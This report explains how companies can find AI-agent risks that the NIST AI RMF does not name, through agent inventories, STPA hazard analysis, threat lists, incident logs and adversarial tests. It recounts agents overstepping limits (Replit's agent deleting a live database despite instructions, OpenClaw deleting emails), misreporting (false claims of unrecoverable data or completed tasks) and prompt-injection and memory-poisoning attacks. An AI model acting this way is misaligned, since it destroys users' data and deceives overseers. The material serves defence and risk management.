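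References to the "latest version" of a framework may also become harder to interpret. NIST calls the draft successor the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", but Colorado's original Act referred to the "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework". The final version will probably count as the same framework under a new name. Still, a company with similar wording in its contracts would be wise to settle this in writing.

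### Whether the fault lies in using the framework as a checklist

The strongest objection to the three-set account is that it misdescribes AI RMF 1.0. The framework does more than list risks. It also includes a Map function, under which organisations identify the risks of their own systems in their own settings. Under Map 1.1, they document a system's possible negative impacts, along with the assumptions and limitations behind that work. In the Playbook, NIST suggests considering "unanticipated, downstream, or other unknown contextual factors" and how changes to a system relate to its impacts. Under the Core, it is "incumbent on Framework users" to keep mapping as a system's capabilities and risks change.

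On this reading, F is not fixed at 26. A company that maps well keeps adding risks until its list approaches all 40. Stopping at 26 misuses the document, which was never meant as a checklist. Some practitioners do use it as one. Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* recommends the framework as a "baseline control set" and refers to Map's 18 "subcategory controls". One article doesn't show how common this habit is, but a reader could easily pick it up.

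The objection is right about the text, and the best remedy follows from it. If the company draws up its own list of 40 risks under Map and compares its controls with that list, it will get the true figure, 60%. This differs from an ordinary gap analysis, which compares the company with the clauses.

An analyst doing an ordinary gap analysis can't easily tell good mapping from bad. Two companies might run the same invoice agent, with one listing 12 risks under Map 1.1 and the other listing 40. If both have a written procedure, a dated record and a named owner, both could score 3. The first company may even score higher overall, because several of the later Measure clauses cover only what the organisation identified during mapping, so it has fewer risks to test. To mark the first company down, the analyst would have to know which risks it had missed, and the framework doesn't list them.

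Legal and customer requirements also encourage the checklist habit. Under Colorado's original Act, a company that wanted the defence had to demonstrate compliance with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an accepted alternative. Demonstrating compliance with general outcomes is hard without breaking them into items and attaching evidence to each, which produces a checklist. Large customers have much the same effect when they send their suppliers a questionnaire based on the framework. NIST can discourage this use of its document but cannot stop it.

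The objection shifts part of the blame from the framework to the people who apply it, but the company with a 92% score still has 16 uncontrolled risks. Scoring what is on the Map list, and not just whether the list exists, would do more to correct the error. An analyst can start by checking where each risk came from. If all 26 came from the framework, and none from a system log, an incident or a conversation with the accounts clerk, the company has copied the list instead of mapping its own system. A score of 3 for Map 1.1 is then too high.

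## Finding unmapped risks by examining the agents in use

A company that copied its list of risks from a framework can build a better list by starting from the agents it runs. It first makes an inventory of those agents, then works out how the riskiest ones could cause harm, and then compares the results with published lists of threats to agents. The inventory has to come first because the company can't analyse agents it doesn't know about.

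### Finding agents that nobody registered

The Govern function of AI RMF 1.0 already includes an inventory of AI systems, and a company can satisfy that clause by having staff register each system. But registration misses agents that an employee connected in an afternoon or that a vendor added to software the company already had. Four kinds of record can reveal these agents.

| Where to look | What to search for | What it misses |
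|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Connections to model providers; accounts that work through the night or make many requests a minute | Agents that run on a vendor's servers, or that use an employee's login at an ordinary pace |
| Service accounts (logins that belong to software) and access keys | Accounts that have no current owner, or whose purpose nobody can explain | Agents that borrow an employee's login |
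| Spending records | Bills from model providers and agent vendors; subscriptions on expense claims | Free tools, and agents included in software the company already pays for |
| Software settings | Agent features in office and finance products; MCP connections; applications that employees have allowed into their mailboxes | Software on personal devices |

Suppose a salesperson connects an agent to the company mailbox using their own login. The company has no service account for the agent, and the access log shows only the salesperson. But the subscription appears on an expense claim, and the mail system's settings list the agent among the applications allowed to read the mailbox. Asking staff also helps, especially if the company promises not to punish honest answers.

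Some agents are hard to spot in a log because their traffic looks like a person's. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as of 31 December 2025. Six send websites identifying text that resembles an ordinary Chrome browser's, and only seven publish stable identifiers that a website can check. If one of the six opens the company's ledger through a web page, its activity will look like an employee's in the ledger's log.

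The lasting remedy is to give each agent its own identity. The second post in NIST's blog series on this subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 27 October. A blog post doesn't give auditors a control they can test, but a company can act on the basic idea now. If the invoice agent has its own account instead of using the clerk's login, the company can see in the ledger's log which changes the agent made.

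Identity is harder to establish between companies. Of the 30 products in the Index, only ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its web requests, which lets the receiving website confirm where they came from.

### What to record for each agent

The inventory needs enough detail for somebody to see what could go wrong. An entry for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
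| Owner | The finance manager |
| Goal | Find out why supplier invoices are unpaid, and settle them |
| Tools | Ledger search, ledger editing, mailbox search, payment release |
| Permissions | Can edit any supplier record, add new suppliers, and pay up to $10,000 without approval |
| Data | Invoices, suppliers' bank details, all mail in the accounts mailbox |
| Memory | Notes about suppliers, kept between sessions |
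| Other agents it calls | None, although some suppliers' emails may come from agents |
| Actions that nobody can undo | Payments, once the bank has settled them |

The permissions should come from the ledger's own settings, because a policy might say that the agent corrects invoices while its role in the ledger also lets it add suppliers. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 reports of incidents with agents. In 20 of them, the agent's environment allowed an action outside its approved scope to take effect. The share is probably lower among all attempts, since those blocked by a permission check are less likely to appear in incident reports. Still, a barrier was missing or too weak in nearly all of these incidents, and an inventory can show where such barriers are missing.

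Security specialists also give permissions a high priority. More than 20 leaders and experts ranked areas of AI security work for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance, and a risk management framework for agentic AI came tenth. The paper discloses that two companies whose staff co-wrote it sell related services. One of these companies also helped design the interviews.

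The entry on other agents matters because a harmful instruction can pass from one agent to another. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent systems, concludes that security depends partly on how an attacker's influence spreads from one party to another and what data and authority it can reach there. For example, an agent that cannot make payments is still a payment risk if it can send requests to one that can.

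Reading the details of an entry together can reveal risks before any formal analysis begins. The invoice agent reads email from strangers and can change bank details. Neither fact stands out alone, but together they show how the fraud that AI RMF 1.0 doesn't name could happen.

### How incomplete the available information is

Some of these facts have to come from the vendor if the agent was bought from one, and many are not public. Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 45 fields of information about each of the 30 products and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). For the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, they found nothing for 135 of 240 entries (56%).

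| Type of product | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Enterprise agents | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications with agent tools | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The enterprise products, which an accounts department is most likely to buy, have the largest gaps. Their vendors tend to define safety as compliance and data security, and they leave many safeguards for the customer to set up. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues point out that the vendor and customer build such an agent together, and that neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

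Information about stopping an agent is also patchy. Twenty of the 30 products have documented ways to pause or stop an agent, while four that run autonomously have none. On some enterprise platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A company should check which options it has before it needs to stop a single agent, for example during a payment run.

These figures come from public documents, so they overstate how much information paying customers lack. Vendors may disclose more under contract, and "none found" doesn't mean that a safeguard is missing. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The Index also leaves out products that companies build for their own use, so it can't show how well companies know their own agents.

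Surveys are a weak way to fill that gap, because respondents can't report agents they don't know about. McKinsey's survey of 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, which Staufer and colleagues cite, found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. This gives a rough idea of how many companies need an inventory, but doesn't show how many have a complete one. A company will learn more by comparing its own register with its service accounts and counting the agents that appear only among the service accounts.

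Test results have similar gaps. Bouke also examined 102 published safety evaluations of agents, and none reported all the data needed to estimate how often an attempt ends in approved completion, a safe stop or an out-of-scope action. A vendor's test report may therefore lack the information a buyer most wants.

A first inventory mainly takes the time of people in IT, finance and each department that runs agents. Keeping it current takes more work, because it goes out of date as soon as somebody connects a new tool. Giving every agent's access an expiry date helps, since an owner who wants the agent to keep working then has to confirm its entry. Even an accurate inventory only lists what an agent can do, so somebody still has to work out when doing it would be harmful.

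### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding hazards in a system before they cause an accident. Engineers developed it for systems such as aircraft, where accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them. Although no component had failed, the cars could not drive off at the port, and the ferries were stuck there until tow trucks arrived.

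An analyst who looks only for broken parts would also find nothing to fix in the invoice fraud example. The agent followed the clerk's instruction, the ledger accepted a valid login, and the bank paid the account it was told to pay.

STPA has four steps.

1. Name the losses that the organisation wants to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss under worst-case conditions.
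2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, through which actions, and with what feedback.
3. Take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. It may be unsafe when the controller doesn't give it, when the controller gives it, when it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or when it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen, and why a safe action might not be carried out properly.

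The third step differs most from an ordinary gap analysis because the analyst draws the questions from the system's own actions and doesn't need a list of known risks. Leveson and Thomas state that their list of four ways an action can be unsafe is provably complete. However, the list covers only the types, and an analyst can still overlook a situation in which an action would be unsafe.

### One action of the invoice agent, from loss to requirement

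The company wants to prevent two losses. In the first (L-1), it loses money, and in the second (L-2), an unpaid supplier stops delivering. Two hazards concern bank details:

- H-1: The account on file for a supplier belongs to somebody else. This can lead to both losses.
- H-2: The account on file for a supplier is out of date. This can lead to L-2.

Neither hazard statement mentions the agent or an email. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes this early, because analysts who do so tend to overlook less obvious ones.

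The control structure has three controllers.

| Controller | Controls | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | The clerk and the agent | Sets limits, stops the agent | A weekly list of payments |
| Accounts clerk | The agent | Types the goal | A short message that the invoice is paid |
| Invoice agent | The ledger and the payment system | Changes bank details, releases payments | Search results and invoice status |

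The agent also receives emails from suppliers, but suppliers have no authority over it, so their emails count as outside information and not as control actions.

Drawing this structure already shows a fault. The clerk is responsible for the agent's work but gets no feedback about changes to bank details. The manager doesn't either, because the weekly list covers only payments.

The analyst then takes the action "change a supplier's bank details" and goes through the four ways in which it could be unsafe.

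| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't change the details when the supplier has moved to a new account and a payment is due | H-2 |
| Given | The agent changes the details when the supplier hasn't asked for a change | H-1 |
| Given with a wrong value | The agent enters the wrong account number when the supplier has asked for a change | H-1 |
| Mistimed | The agent changes the details only after releasing a payment to the supplier's closed account | H-2 |
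| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | Not applicable, because the change is a single action | None |

Each entry describes the real situation and leaves the cause for later. "The agent changes the details because it was fooled by an email" would be a poor entry because it covers only one way the harm could happen. The handbook also warns analysts to double-check anything they mark as not applicable. For example, if the ledger kept a separate record for each of a supplier's branches, the agent could stop halfway through the updates.

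Reversing the second entry gives the constraint that the agent must not change a supplier's bank details unless the supplier has asked for the change. Stating the constraint doesn't ensure that the agent follows it, so the analyst asks why the agent might break it and finds at least three reasons.

A fraudster could send an email in the supplier's name, and the agent has no reliable way to tell it from a real one. Leveson and Thomas include such cases by adding to the ordinary analysis the question of how an adversary could bring this about. It could also happen without an attacker, if a different supplier with a similar name reports a new account and the agent edits the wrong record. The agent might also rely on an old note in its memory that was wrong from the start.

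All three reasons lead to much the same safety requirement:

*The ledger must reject any change to a supplier's bank details until an employee has confirmed it by phoning the number that was on file before the request arrived. No account that an agent uses may record this confirmation.*

The ledger enforces the rule regardless of what the model outputs. The company can test the rule by having the agent attempt an unconfirmed change in a test copy of the system. If the finance department already requires its staff to phone suppliers, the analysis shows that the agent can bypass that requirement.

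The other entries add more requirements. A late change can also cause a loss, so an employee has to make the call within, say, two working days, with the payment on hold until then. Because feedback is missing, the agent's closing message must also list every record it changed. The program around the model should compile that list from its log, because the model could leave something out.

The same questions apply to people. The finance manager, who reviews payments weekly, might try to stop a payment only after the bank has settled it. That is a mistimed control action, and reviewing the payments more carefully would not correct the timing.

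The analyst didn't need to have heard of prompt injection, the usual name for attacks with hidden instructions. They identified the risk by working from the action and the loss, and this is how STPA can find risks that a framework doesn't name.

### Published uses of STPA on AI agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has tools to list events, change events and send email. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment at a clinic that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues, but the email reveals what the appointment is for. The harm came from using the tools in combination, even though each tool worked properly and nobody attacked the agent.

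The researchers listed what the user and the other attendees value, such as privacy and timely notice, and turned each value into a possible loss. From these losses they derived two requirements. Emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and every change must be followed promptly by a notice to all other attendees. They then rewrote the requirements as rules that software outside the agent could enforce before each tool call.

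Doshi and colleagues checked the rules with Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for sequences of steps that break a rule. Alloy quickly found leaks of private data when the model lacked the rules, but found none within the limits of the search when the model included them. The agent could still reschedule events and notify people under the rules. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because the researchers tested a model of the system rather than a running agent, and the rules depend on accurate labels for which data is private.

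In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a larger case, a coding agent inside a company that develops advanced AI. They used public documents to reconstruct a generic company with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. They identified six losses and eight hazards.

One unsafe control action was a shutdown order that comes after the agent has already produced harmful output. The safety team might recognise the danger in time but be delayed too long by its own approval procedure, or the warning signal might sit in a queue. In both cases, the team's decision would be correct but have no effect. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also identifies timing as a particular difficulty, because AI can act much faster than the people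 who control it.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods, which revealed problems that STPA did not. With one of them, they examined the safety frameworks that AI companies publish and found four control actions, including pausing a system, with no named person or team to carry them out. The frameworks named someone who could widen an agent's deployment but no one who could narrow it. The company with the invoice agent could check whether it has named someone who can lower the agent's payment limit, as well as someone who can raise it.

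The other method dealt with how ordinary work can gradually weaken good controls. Staff might grant a few more exceptions each month and remove alarms that never seem to detect anything. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken several controls at once. STPA is less suited to finding this drift because it starts from the controls as designed.

The study shows that STPA can produce plausible hazards for an agent, but not how often those hazards occur. The researchers had no data from inside a company and did not rank their findings. They acknowledge that other analysts could identify different hazards from the same documents. Neither they nor Doshi and colleagues compared STPA with a framework-based gap analysis of the same agent, so STPA's advantage for finding unmapped risks is still only inferred from how the method works.

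STPA has also found hazards in the tools that perform it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied the method to a system that uses a language model to help with safety analysis. The hazards included unlogged calls to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. An analyst who uses an agent to do the gap analysis should therefore add that agent to the inventory.

### The cost of STPA and how it fails

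Sources disagree about how much work STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas write that in comparisons with traditional methods, it took much less time and fewer resources and found more causes of accidents. They promote the method, and the evidence they cite is mostly workshop presentations. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* calls such methods labour-intensive and treats cost as the main obstacle to wider use. Both could be right, since a method can take less work than the usual analysis of an aircraft and still be a lot of work for an accounts department.

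Training adds to the effort. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, a tutorial on a newer way to do the fourth step, Thomas (2024) tells readers that they need practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Language models can take over some of the repetitive work, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest loss scenarios, but they warn that its suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider and don't guarantee full coverage.

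A company can reduce the work by analyzing only actions that nobody can undo, or that the agent may take after reading text from outsiders. For the invoice agent, these are changing bank details, adding a supplier and releasing a payment. Four questions about each action make twelve in total, which a small team can manage.

The method fails most easily when the diagram is incomplete. If the analyst forgets that the agent can add suppliers, no one will ask about that action, and the finished tables will look just as thorough. Comparing the diagram with the tools and permissions in the inventory catches such omissions if the inventory is accurate.

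It also helps to have different kinds of people look at the diagram. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) used public registers of government algorithms as the starting point for a system map. The participants came from outside the usual circle of designers and managers, and their input then informed a full STPA. For the invoice agent, a supplier might point out something the finance department had not considered, such as how often suppliers change banks.

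### Comparing the results with threat lists made for agents

Threat lists record attacks that have happened or that researchers have shown to be possible. A company is unlikely to identify all of these by itself. Three lists are particularly useful for agents.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is the shortest. Seven of its headings mostly concern attacks, in which an attacker may redirect an agent's goal, misuse its tools, exploit its identity or privileges, compromise a supplier's component, make the agent run harmful code, corrupt its memory, or tamper with messages between agents. The other three cover failures that spread from one agent to others, people's excessive trust in agents, and agents that depart from their intended behaviour.

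These headings clearly cover four of the six agent risks that AI RMF 1.0 does not name: hidden instructions, excessive permissions, corrupted memory and failures that spread. Delegation falls partly under identity and privileges. Irreversible actions have no heading of their own, probably because they make other failures worse rather than being a type of attack.

MITRE ATLAS is a larger catalogue from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. It groups attackers' methods by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. Some entries concern agents, such as those on tampering with an agent's memory or settings and on sending data out through its tools. ATLAS also describes real cases and research demonstrations. It suits a security team tracing an attack from beginning to end, but an accounts department would probably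 find it hard to use without help.

NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026 is mainly a common vocabulary. NIST classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The broad kinds of attack listed in its keywords are evasion, data poisoning, privacy breaches and abuse. A separate index of attacks on agents allows what NIST calls "fine-grain referencing", so an analyst can cite a specific entry in a finding and another company can look it up.

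To use any of these lists, the analyst checks which part of the inventory each entry affects. If an entry applies, the analyst records what would prevent the harm. If it doesn't, the analyst should record why, citing a fact in the inventory such as "this agent keeps no memory between sessions", to know which answers to reopen when that fact changes. With a good inventory, going through the ten OWASP headings for one agent could take as little as an afternoon.

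The analyst should also check each risk from the inventory and the hazard analysis against the threat lists and mark those that match no entry. If every risk matches an entry, the company's agent may be very ordinary, or the analyst may have read the lists first and found only risks already on them. It is therefore best to finish the hazard analysis before reading the lists.

Threat lists also have limits. The email about the clinic appointment involved no attacker, so a catalogue of attacks is little help with it. A threat demonstrated by researchers may be rare in practice. *SoK* cautions that a weakness shown in a benchmark is not evidence that the same failure is common in deployed systems.

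Chu criticises lists sorted by type of attack because they don't show which component needs protection and because they treat attacks as single events, which doesn't fit slow ones such as corrupted memory. Chu instead divides an agent into seven layers: the model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, outside suppliers and governance. An appendix matches OWASP and ATLAS entries to these layers. Chu has also published a machine-readable template for an agent's parts list, which could help with the inventory.

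According to Chu, a control at one layer cannot detect an attack at another. For instance, a filter on incoming email won't detect a false note that is already in memory. But the requirement for a phone call doesn't depend on detecting the attack, so it blocks the change to the bank details whether the cause is an email, a note or a mistake. This is a good reason to put the strongest controls where the harm would occur, and to use the threat lists to check for routes around them.

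The main risk with a threat list is that companies will use it as another checklist. A company could score itself against the ten OWASP headings, report 100%, and repeat with a newer document the mistake it made with AI RMF 1.0.

### Which method finds which risk

The invoice agent's four severe unmapped risks show how far the three methods overlap.

| Risk | Inventory | STPA | Threat lists |
|---|---|---|---|
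| An email redirects a supplier's payments | Shows that the agent reads outside email and can change bank details | Finds it by asking when a change of details is unsafe | Name it |
| The agent adds a fictitious supplier and pays it | Shows that the agent can add suppliers | Finds it if the diagram includes that action | Reach it through general headings on tools and privileges |
| A fraudster splits a large false bill into invoices below the approval limit | Shows the limit | Finds it by asking when releasing a payment is unsafe | Unlikely to help, because this is ordinary invoice fraud |
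| A false note in memory misdirects later payments | Shows that the agent keeps notes | Finds it if the analyst considers memory as a cause | Name it |

STPA is the only one of the three likely to find the split bill directly. Each payment of $9,900 is within the agent's permissions, and no part of the system has to malfunction. An analyst using STPA would ask when a payment below the limit could still be unsafe. One answer is when it is part of a larger purchase that should have gone to the manager.

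The threat lists help most with the false note, because an analyst who had never heard of such attacks could easily leave memory out of the analysis. The inventory helps most with the fictitious supplier, because the agent's power to add suppliers came with its role in the ledger and isn't apparent from its stated goal.

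## Finding unmapped risks from incidents and tests, and estimating how many remain

Inventories, STPA and threat lists all depend on what somebody has foreseen or read about. A company can also learn from what its agents have already done and from how they behave in deliberately difficult tests. An event that fits no clause of the framework may point to an unmapped risk.

### Which events to collect

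Official definitions of an incident leave out some of the most informative events. In *AI Incident Management*, the opening talk at NIST's May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident: attacks on an AI system, and harm caused by the use or failure of an AI system without such an attack.

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover part of the second category with the term "control incident", which excludes anything an attacker directed. The agencies point out that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's system without being told to. An unauthorised payment can be a control incident without any cybersecurity breach. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that didn't become a control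 incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

Older definitions fit agents less well. Under US federal law and NIST's incident-response guidelines, a cybersecurity incident endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". Anthropic (2026), in its reply to NIST's request for information, gives three examples that this wording misses:

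- A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a certain person, meaning only those that meet both conditions. The agent deletes every email that meets either one.
- An agent without access to email sends a message anyway, by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters that it may read.

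Nobody attacked these agents, and all three stayed within their permissions. Wallsten and Lam report that Microsoft raised the same objection to the definition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* similarly proposes monitoring for agents that depart from their authorised purpose while holding valid credentials.

Anthropic finds the problem in several NIST documents. All seven sample incidents in the incident-response guidelines begin with an attacker, and NIST's draft guide to the misuse of AI models excludes accidents. The April 2024 draft of the Generative AI Profile listed misaligned or badly specified goals as a risk, but NIST dropped that wording from the final version.

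But Anthropic's argument addresses only half of the legal definition. The other half, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote in a footnote, counts violations of security and acceptable use policies as incidents. If a company's policy prohibits the agent from contacting staff, the calendar message is an incident. The email deletion probably breaks no policy, so Anthropic's point still holds for that case. A company can close part of this gap itself by writing down what each agent must not do.

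Four events show how the definitions would apply to the invoice agent.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's email leads the agent to change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No, because an attacker directed the change |
| The clerk asks the agent to settle one invoice, and it pays all the supplier's open invoices | Only if this broke a policy | Yes, if the extra payments were significant |
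| The agent tries to do the same, but the payment system refuses | Probably not | Near-miss |
| The clerk types the wrong invoice number, and the agent pays that invoice | No | No, because the agent followed its instruction |

The company should record all four. The last fits neither definition, but it shows that nothing checks the clerk's instruction before money leaves the account. A broad rule works best for finding unmapped risks. Under such a rule, the company would log any event in which the agent changed, disclosed or spent something in a way its owner would not have approved, or came close to doing so.

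NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend setting criteria for severity in advance. A company will probably need its own scale. *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson's keynote at the May workshop, rates losses below $10,000 as negligible and losses up to $1 million as minor. That scale suits a survey of global risks, but it would rate almost every wrong payment by the invoice agent as negligible.

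### What to record before something goes wrong

A company can learn much more from an event if it can find out why it happened. NIST's report on the workshop, IR 8621, covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A Chinese-language news summary, 商傳媒's *NIST揭AI資安應變缺口 監控與鑑識面臨挑戰* (2026), describes three difficulties the report identifies. Attacks and changes in behaviour are hard to detect while a model is running. Isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach many tools and services. Because an AI system can give different results under similar conditions, investigators can't simply replay an event to find its cause.

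Participants recommended more detailed monitoring of running models, common formats for incident reports, and containment plans based on what each agent is authorised to do. They also suggested practice exercises for agent failures.

In the abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), speakers disagree somewhat about how much has to change for AI incidents. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that these incidents need the same planning cycle as any others, applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. James Perry of CrowdStrike said that traditional methods weren't designed for AI infrastructure, which often keeps no logs. But Saul also wanted companies to identify, before an incident occurs, the logs they will need. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity warned that an investigation will fail unless the company has already captured what it needs to reproduce the agent's behaviour.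 CrowdStrike and Zenity sell security products in this area, but the advice about logs doesn't depend on buying them.

For each run of the invoice agent, a useful record would include:

- the model's version, its standing instructions, and the agent's tools and limits at the time
- all the text that the model received, including emails and search results
- every tool call, including those that the ledger or payment system refused
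- every note that the agent read from memory or added to it
- every approval, correction or stop by an employee

These logs will contain suppliers' bank details and private correspondence, so the company also has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

### Matching events to clauses

With the records in place, an analyst can work through them in five steps.

1. Collect events from a fixed period, such as the last six months. Reversed payments, corrected records, refused tool calls, suppliers' complaints and occasions when somebody stopped the agent are good places to start.
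2. Describe each event in one sentence, as in the coverage check, and include harm that could have followed as well as harm that did.
3. Look for a clause that names the risk, again ignoring catch-all clauses.
4. If a clause fits only by stretching, write down the reading that makes it fit. For example, Map 4.2 covers a false note in memory only if the agent's notes count as a "component" of the system.
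5. Treat the events that fit no clause, or only a stretched one, as candidate unmapped risks. Merge those that share a cause and an action, since twenty refused payments may all come from one fault.

One event is enough to add a risk to the list, because it proves the risk exists. It doesn't show how often the event will happen again.

Hindsight is the main source of error here. Once people know how an event ended, almost any clause about safety or oversight seems relevant. The colleague test from the coverage check also helps with this, as long as the colleague sees only a description of the agent as it was the day before the event.

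### Three documented cases

The Replit incident of July 2025 reveals two risks. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes. The agent still ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he later restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

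This was a control incident under the October definition, because the agent broke an explicit limit when neither its operator nor an attacker had directed it to. The closest clause in AI RMF 1.0 is Map 4.2, on internal risk controls. A careful analyst could have used it to ask whether the agent could alter the live database. But Lemkin's limit was only a sentence in a conversation, and no clause distinguishes a limit the model reads from one that other software enforces.

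The false statement about recovery is a separate risk. Measure 2.5, on showing that a system is valid and reliable, covers it only if read broadly, because the measure doesn't mention what a system reports about its own actions. The Generative AI Profile is a closer match because it lists confabulation. The invoice agent would make the same kind of error if it reported that invoice 4471 had been paid when the payment had failed.

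In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Yue had asked it to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the program shortened the agent's conversation history to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting emails. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

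AI RMF 1.0 does fairly well here. An analyst applying Measure 2.3, which covers realistic test conditions, might have tried a full-sized inbox and exposed the fault. Manage 2.4, which covers deactivating a system, could have prompted a check that the agent would stop on command. But the framework doesn't explain why inbox size matters, so an analyst who didn't know that an agent can lose its safety instructions during a long task would have had little reason to test for it.

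The third case is a near-miss in the ordinary sense. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An outsider could have made it leak internal data by sending an email, even if the recipient clicked nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Measure 2.7, on security, and Measure 2.10, on privacy, both apply, but an analyst couldn't learn from either that the assistant could leak data just by reading an email. Under the October definition this isn't a control near-miss, because an attacker would have directed the action, so a company that logged only control incidents and control near-misses wouldn't record it.

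### What public databases can show

All three cases became public because the person affected or a researcher chose to disclose them. A finance department that pays the wrong supplier has little reason to disclose it. Thompson notes that most harm from AI goes unreported, even though the number of reports in the public AI Incident Database is growing quickly.

The quality of the reports is also a problem. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a workshop abstract published by NIST, compares AI incident reports with those in aviation and computer security. Turri says that AI reports often rely on second-hand accounts and lack information about the system involved. An analyst may therefore learn that an agent deleted a database but not which permissions it had.

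Public databases are still a good source of candidate risks. For each report about a similar agent, the analyst can check whether the company's own agent has tools and permissions that would allow the same incident. The number of reports is a poor guide to how likely an incident is, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, similarly wrote in the abstract of another workshop talk that isolated incidents offer little insight into the probability of recurrence.

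Turri suggests several improvements based on other industries, including a mandatory federal repository and a channel for anonymous reports. A company can set up its own anonymous channel so that a clerk can report a mistake without fear of blame. Turri also proposes linking incident reports to registers of AI systems, which a company can do by adding each incident to the agent's entry in its inventory.

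### Adversarial tests

Tests can reveal a risk before it causes an incident. Anthropic told NIST that the attacks on agents it described came from its own research and testing, not from observed incidents. Some tests measure how often a known failure occurs, while others are designed to find failures nobody has listed. Finding unmapped risks depends mostly on the second kind.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports on a public competition with 22 AI agents and 44 realistic scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) made an agent break its rules. Most agents failed on most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. These agents are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The organisers also chose the forbidden behaviours in advance, which made the study better at measuring known risks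 than at finding new ones.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a more open test in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave agents email accounts, memory, files and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, some using them normally and others trying to cause trouble. The paper describes eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, passed unsafe practices to each other, or reported that a task was complete when it was not. The study can't show how common these failures are, but it found several that a fixed list of tests could easily have missed.

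A company can run a smaller version of the open test on a copy of its own system with invented data. Changing one condition at a time makes the results easier to explain.

| What to vary | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Amount of work | Ten open invoices, then a thousand |
| Memory | No notes, then several months of notes, some of them wrong |
| Outside information | A supplier's email that contradicts the ledger |
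| Instructions | A vague request, or one with two possible meanings |
| Permissions | The usual role in the ledger, then a narrower one |
| Failures elsewhere | The payment system stops responding halfway through a payment |
| Repetition | The same case 25 times |

Repeating a test can change the result considerably. In NIST's January 2025 blog post on agent hijacking, the average success rate of a set of attacks rose from 57% to 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times. Tests of an agent's memory also have to last more than one session, because false information stored there can cause harm weeks later.

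The testers need the same records they would need for a real incident, plus the result they expected. They should compare the ledger before and after each run instead of relying on the agent's final message, which may be wrong.

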